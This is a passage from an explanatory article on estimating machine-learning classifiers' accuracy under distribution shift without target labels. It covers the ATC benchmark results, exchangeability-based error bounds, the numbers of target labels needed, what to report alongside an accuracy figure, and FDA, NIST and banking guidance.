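where λ_train and λ_test are the two parts of λ, opt_train is the lowest source error in the class, and η is now a setting that the analyst chooses. If λ_train and opt_train add up to 1%, the best choice is η = 0.1, and the two terms that contain η already add 20 percentage points. The 2026 paper improves this dependence on source error. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing* takes a different route, with learners that accept every target whose inputs are neither too spread out nor too tightly bunched, for certain classes of labelling function.

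A learner can also decline to predict on individual inputs instead of declining the whole target population. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs such a learner from learners that can only accept or decline an entire population. A hospital could then use the classifier on the accepted scans and send the rest to a radiologist, but the guarantee would cover only errors on the accepted scans.

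## How far should a label-free accuracy figure be trusted?

Garg and colleagues prove that no label-free method works for every kind of shift. In the same paper, they report that their own method, ATC, had an average error of only a few percentage points on most benchmarks. Both results can hold because the theorem covers all possible shifts, including the worst one for each method, while a benchmark gives the average error on a limited set of shifts. A method that does well on every benchmark can therefore still fail on a new shift, such as data from another hospital.

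### Benchmark results

ATC sets a confidence threshold on source data and reports the share of target inputs above it as the accuracy. Garg and colleagues compared it in 2022 with four earlier methods. These are some of the average errors, in percentage points, after calibration on the source:

| Target data | Best earlier method | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected anew | 5.8 | 0.8 |
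| CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise and similar defects | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Cell images (WILDS) | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Product reviews (WILDS) | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Online comments (WILDS) | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| BREEDS, Entity-13, new subpopulations | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| BREEDS, Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 29.3 | 18.3 |

The paper's abstract describes ATC as two to four times more accurate than earlier methods, but on the four WILDS datasets, which represent shifts that occur in practice, the factor was only 1.1 to 1.6. Garg and colleagues also report errors of 0.4 to 5.8 points outside BREEDS, but their table lists a higher error for online comments.

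BREEDS groups ImageNet's categories into broader classes, so a classifier can be trained on some breeds of dog and tested on others. On the four BREEDS datasets, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 4 to 10 points when the target had the same subpopulations as the source, and 7 to 18 points when it had new ones. At 18 points, the true accuracy could easily be 62% when the estimate is 80%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

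A newer approach learns from many shifted datasets whose labels are known. In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a model's accuracy on a new dataset. Its inputs are three measures of how far the model's internal outputs on that dataset differ from those on its training data. For training, they generated millions of artificial examples, drew 30,000 datasets from them and recorded the true accuracy of a pool of reference models. To assess a new model, the method first adjusts 512 numbers using that model's accuracy on some of the labelled datasets. It needs no labels from the target dataset.

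The average error was 3.8 points for image classifiers and 3.7 for models that translate questions into database queries, compared with 17.5 and 17.7 for ATC in the same tests. But ATC did not have access to the other labelled datasets. Averaging the model's accuracy on the labelled datasets most similar to the target gave an error of about 10 points, so much of the advantage over ATC probably comes from the extra labels.

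ATC's average error was below 8 points on every 2022 benchmark outside BREEDS and above 17 points in the 2026 tests. The two sets of tests used different models and tasks as well as different shifts, but no single error figure describes the method.

Han and colleagues found similar variation for prediction sets. They tested a classifier of human actions whose sets were meant to contain the true label 90% of the time, and chose the thresholds for each class using labelled source data. The sets contained the true label 93% of the time for new camera angles, 88% for new people and 49% for a dataset recorded with a different sensor. Han and colleagues say that no one could have predicted from the source thresholds alone which result to expect.

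### When past shifts are evidence about a new one

Suppose an analyst has used an estimator on 19 past targets and later obtained their labels. Write e₁, …, e₁₉ for the absolute differences between estimated and true accuracy, and e₂₀ for the unknown error on a new target. The errors are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when we reorder them. Each of the 20 errors then has the same chance of being the largest. If there are no ties, that chance is 1/20, and ties can only reduce the chance that e₂₀ is larger than all the others. So

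P(e₂₀ > max(e₁, …, e₁₉)) ≤ 1/20 = 5%.

If the largest past error was 9 points and the new estimate is 74%, the analyst can report an interval from 65% to 83%. The average past error would not justify such a guarantee, because an average of 3 points probably means some past errors were larger, and the next one could be too.

Han and colleagues use the same argument for individual examples in their Proposition 1. With n past values, the limit that holds with probability 1 − α is the value ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For n = 19 and α = 0.05, this is the 19th and largest value. With 10 past shifts, the rank would be 11, higher than the number of values, so the argument gives no limit at the 95% level. With 99 past shifts, the limit is the fifth-largest error.

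The 5% is an average over all the sets of past shifts the analyst might have seen. If the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution, there is a 14% chance that the 19 past errors are small enough for a new error to exceed them all more than 10% of the time.

This guarantee is compatible with the two-worlds argument because it does not hold for each shift separately. All the labels in the new target could still be reversed, but exchangeability implies that such an extreme case is no more likely there than in any past target.

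An analyst can sometimes make the errors exchangeable by design. Suppose a health service introduces a classifier at 20 hospitals and can pay for labels at 19. If it chooses the unlabelled hospital at random, the chance of choosing the one with the largest error is at most 5%, whatever shifts have occurred. This bound is not guaranteed if the service leaves out the only hospital without a radiologist, because that hospital may also have unusual patients or old equipment. The bound can also fail when the labels come from 19 past months and the classifier will be used in the coming month, because the population may be changing steadily.

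The analyst must also choose the estimator before looking at its errors on the 19 shifts, because tuning it on those shifts makes its errors there smaller than they would be on a new shift. An analyst who wants to learn from past shifts therefore needs to train on some of them and measure the error on others.

A large number of datasets can still cover few kinds of shift. The 30,000 datasets of Pham and colleagues are random selections from one artificial collection, so results on some of them are good evidence about other selections from it, but a real hospital's scans do not come from that collection. An image generator changed the lighting, materials, camera, background or surroundings in the images, and software then removed pictures that no longer matched their label. The collection therefore excludes shifts in which the label changes but the image does not, such as a new definition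 of a disease.

Pham and colleagues tested the effect of less complete training data. The average error rose from 3.1 points to 7.5 when the reference models covered less than a quarter of the tested architectures, and to 6.8 when the training data covered at most a quarter of the collection. They describe this as graceful degradation, but the tests do not show how large the error would be for kinds of shift missing from the collection. The "± 0.8" beside their average error describes uncertainty about the average, so it does not limit the error on a new dataset.

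A correction learned from past shifts can fall short on a new kind of shift. Garg and colleagues took an earlier estimator based on changes in confidence and fitted a regression to its errors, using labelled targets with the same subpopulations as the source. On targets with new subpopulations, this correction reduced the estimator's average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without any such fitting.

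The past data may also lack some combinations of changes. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, researchers have mostly studied performance estimation under strong assumptions about where a change originates. The paper considers cases where the population and the quality of the data change together. If nineteen past shifts each involved only one of these changes, they would provide little evidence about accuracy at a hospital with both.

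### Shifts that someone has chosen

Exchangeability fails when someone who knows the estimator chooses the shift to make its estimate wrong. The estimator's errors on past shifts that nobody designed then don't show how large its error will be on this one. For example, if fraudsters learn to copy the amounts, times and shops of honest payments, the inputs look familiar and the classifier remains confident. An estimate based on importance weights or confidence therefore stays high while accuracy falls.

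Choosing which site to report can have a similar effect without any change to the data. Suppose a vendor estimates accuracy at 100 new sites, and the true accuracy is 80% at all of them. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors are independent and have the same distribution as the 19 past errors. The 5% limit holds for any site that the vendor names in advance. But if the vendor advertises the site with the highest estimate, the error there exceeds the largest past error about 72% of the time. This is because about 50 of the 100 estimates are too high, and each of those 50 errors and the 19 past ones is equally likely to be the largest, so the largest is one of the 50 with probability 50/69.

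Developers can also make an estimate unreliable by trying to raise it. If a company rewards them for high average confidence on target inputs, they can raise every confidence score without changing any predictions. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe named the law as a major challenge for monitoring.

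### What a few target labels can do

A random sample of labelled target inputs gives an accuracy estimate that does not depend on any assumption about the shift. For a margin of ε at 95% confidence, the usual normal approximation requires

n = 1.96² · A(1 − A)/ε²

labels, where A is the accuracy. Near 80% accuracy, a margin of five percentage points needs 246 labels, or about 250. Near 50%, the same margin needs 385.

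Hoeffding's inequality requires neither the approximation nor a guess for A. With n labels, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this bound to 5% gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²), or 738 labels for a margin of five percentage points at any accuracy.

| Margin (percentage points) | Labels needed near 80% accuracy (normal approximation) | Labels needed at any accuracy (Hoeffding) |
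|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62 | 185 |
| 5 | 246 | 738 |
| 2 | 1,537 | 4,612 |

These numbers do not depend on the size of the target population or the number of input variables. In the earlier example with ten shifted variables, 100,000 source labels were only about as informative as five target labels, so a hospital in that position would learn far more from 250 labels of its own.

In the running example, 200 random target labels are usually enough to distinguish the two classic assumptions. The classifier f should be right on about 164 of the 200 under covariate shift and 148 under label shift. An analyst who chooses covariate shift when f is right on at least 157, and label shift otherwise, is wrong less than 10% of the time, whichever assumption holds. Labelling only a's would take fewer labels, but a random sample also measures overall accuracy, even when neither assumption holds.

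The analyst can also combine the labels with a label-free estimate. Let r(x) be the estimated probability that f is right on x, fixed before the sample is drawn. The analyst averages r(x) over all target inputs, then adds the average of 1{f(x) = y} − r(x) over the labelled ones. The expected value of this sum is the true accuracy, even if r is wrong.

For example, suppose the analyst assumes covariate shift and sets r to 0.75 for a and 0.875 for b, but label shift has occurred. The first average is 0.8225 and the expected value of the second is −0.0825, so the expected estimate is 0.74. With 200 labels, this estimate is about as precise as the plain fraction of correct answers from 235 labels. A better r would save more labels.

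All of this requires a random sample. Suppose label shift has occurred, and doctors confirm the diagnosis for every target patient with a shadow but only a fifth of those without one. The classifier is right on about 90% of the confirmed cases but only 74% of all target patients. If the doctors chose that fifth at random, counting each patient in it five times corrects the overestimate.

Experiments by Ulichney and Coston show a related bias from selective labels in the source data. An estimator that corrected only for covariate shift overestimated the risk in every target hospital, and the bias grew as labelling depended more on patients' characteristics.

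A few hundred labels are also not enough to assess every class. If a class makes up 1% of the target, a random sample needs about 24,600 labels to include 246 from that class. Han and colleagues consider a 60-class problem in which prediction sets must contain the true label for at least 90% of the examples in each class. To guarantee this for all classes at once with 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, before it can exclude any label from a set. Even then, its sets were more than four times as large as those of a method without this guarantee.

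### What to report with the figure

Han and colleagues recommend stating the shift assumption, checking whether it identifies the answer, and collecting target labels if it does not. A reader who has to act on an accuracy figure needs somewhat more. For the running example, a report could contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Estimate | 74% |
| Assumption | The share of scans with a shadow is the same as in the source among ill patients, and also among healthy ones (label shift) |
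| Reason to believe it | Same scanner, same definition of the disease, same referral rules |
| Tests passed | Two patterns among scans without a shadow appear in 20% and 22% of the target, as label shift predicts |
| Interval if the assumption fails slightly | 68% to 80%, if the share of scans with a shadow may have changed by up to five points in each class |
| Estimate under a rival assumption | 82% (covariate shift) |

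Anyone who reports a label-free accuracy figure should write out the assumption it depends on, because authors use names such as "covariate shift" in different senses. They should also support the assumption with evidence that another person can check, such as a record of which scanner a hospital used.

The interval follows from the label-shift equations. At one end, 95% of healthy and 25% of ill patients have scans without a shadow, and accuracy is 80%. At the other end, the figures are 85% and 35%, and accuracy is 68%. The rival estimate is outside this interval because covariate shift would require larger changes, of about 9 points among healthy patients and 13 among ill ones. Reporting only the interval would hide the possibility of covariate shift. Sampling error should have a separate margin.

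These figures may be enough for a decision if the clinic needs an accuracy of at least 65%, because the whole interval and the rival estimate are above that level. If it needs 78%, the two assumptions lead to opposite decisions, so the clinic should collect labels.

### Official guidance

Official documents on monitoring deployed AI mention the lack of labels but call for little of this information. In their report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao and colleagues describe challenges that include missing labels and a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods, but they set no requirements. One workshop participant called the recording of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated".

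The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asked in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) how people measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, which data they rely on and what triggers a closer evaluation. One question concerns incomplete data, but none covers how to estimate accuracy when the correct diagnosis is missing. The FDA states that the document is not guidance.

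The FDA also has a research programme, described in its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*, to develop tools that detect changes in a device's inputs and monitor the performance of its outputs. Monitoring only the distributions of inputs and outputs would not be enough to measure accuracy, because in the running example both distributions are the same under covariate shift as under label shift.

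For banks, the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators, sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for not following it. None of these documents therefore requires a hospital or bank to disclose the assumption behind a label-free accuracy figure.
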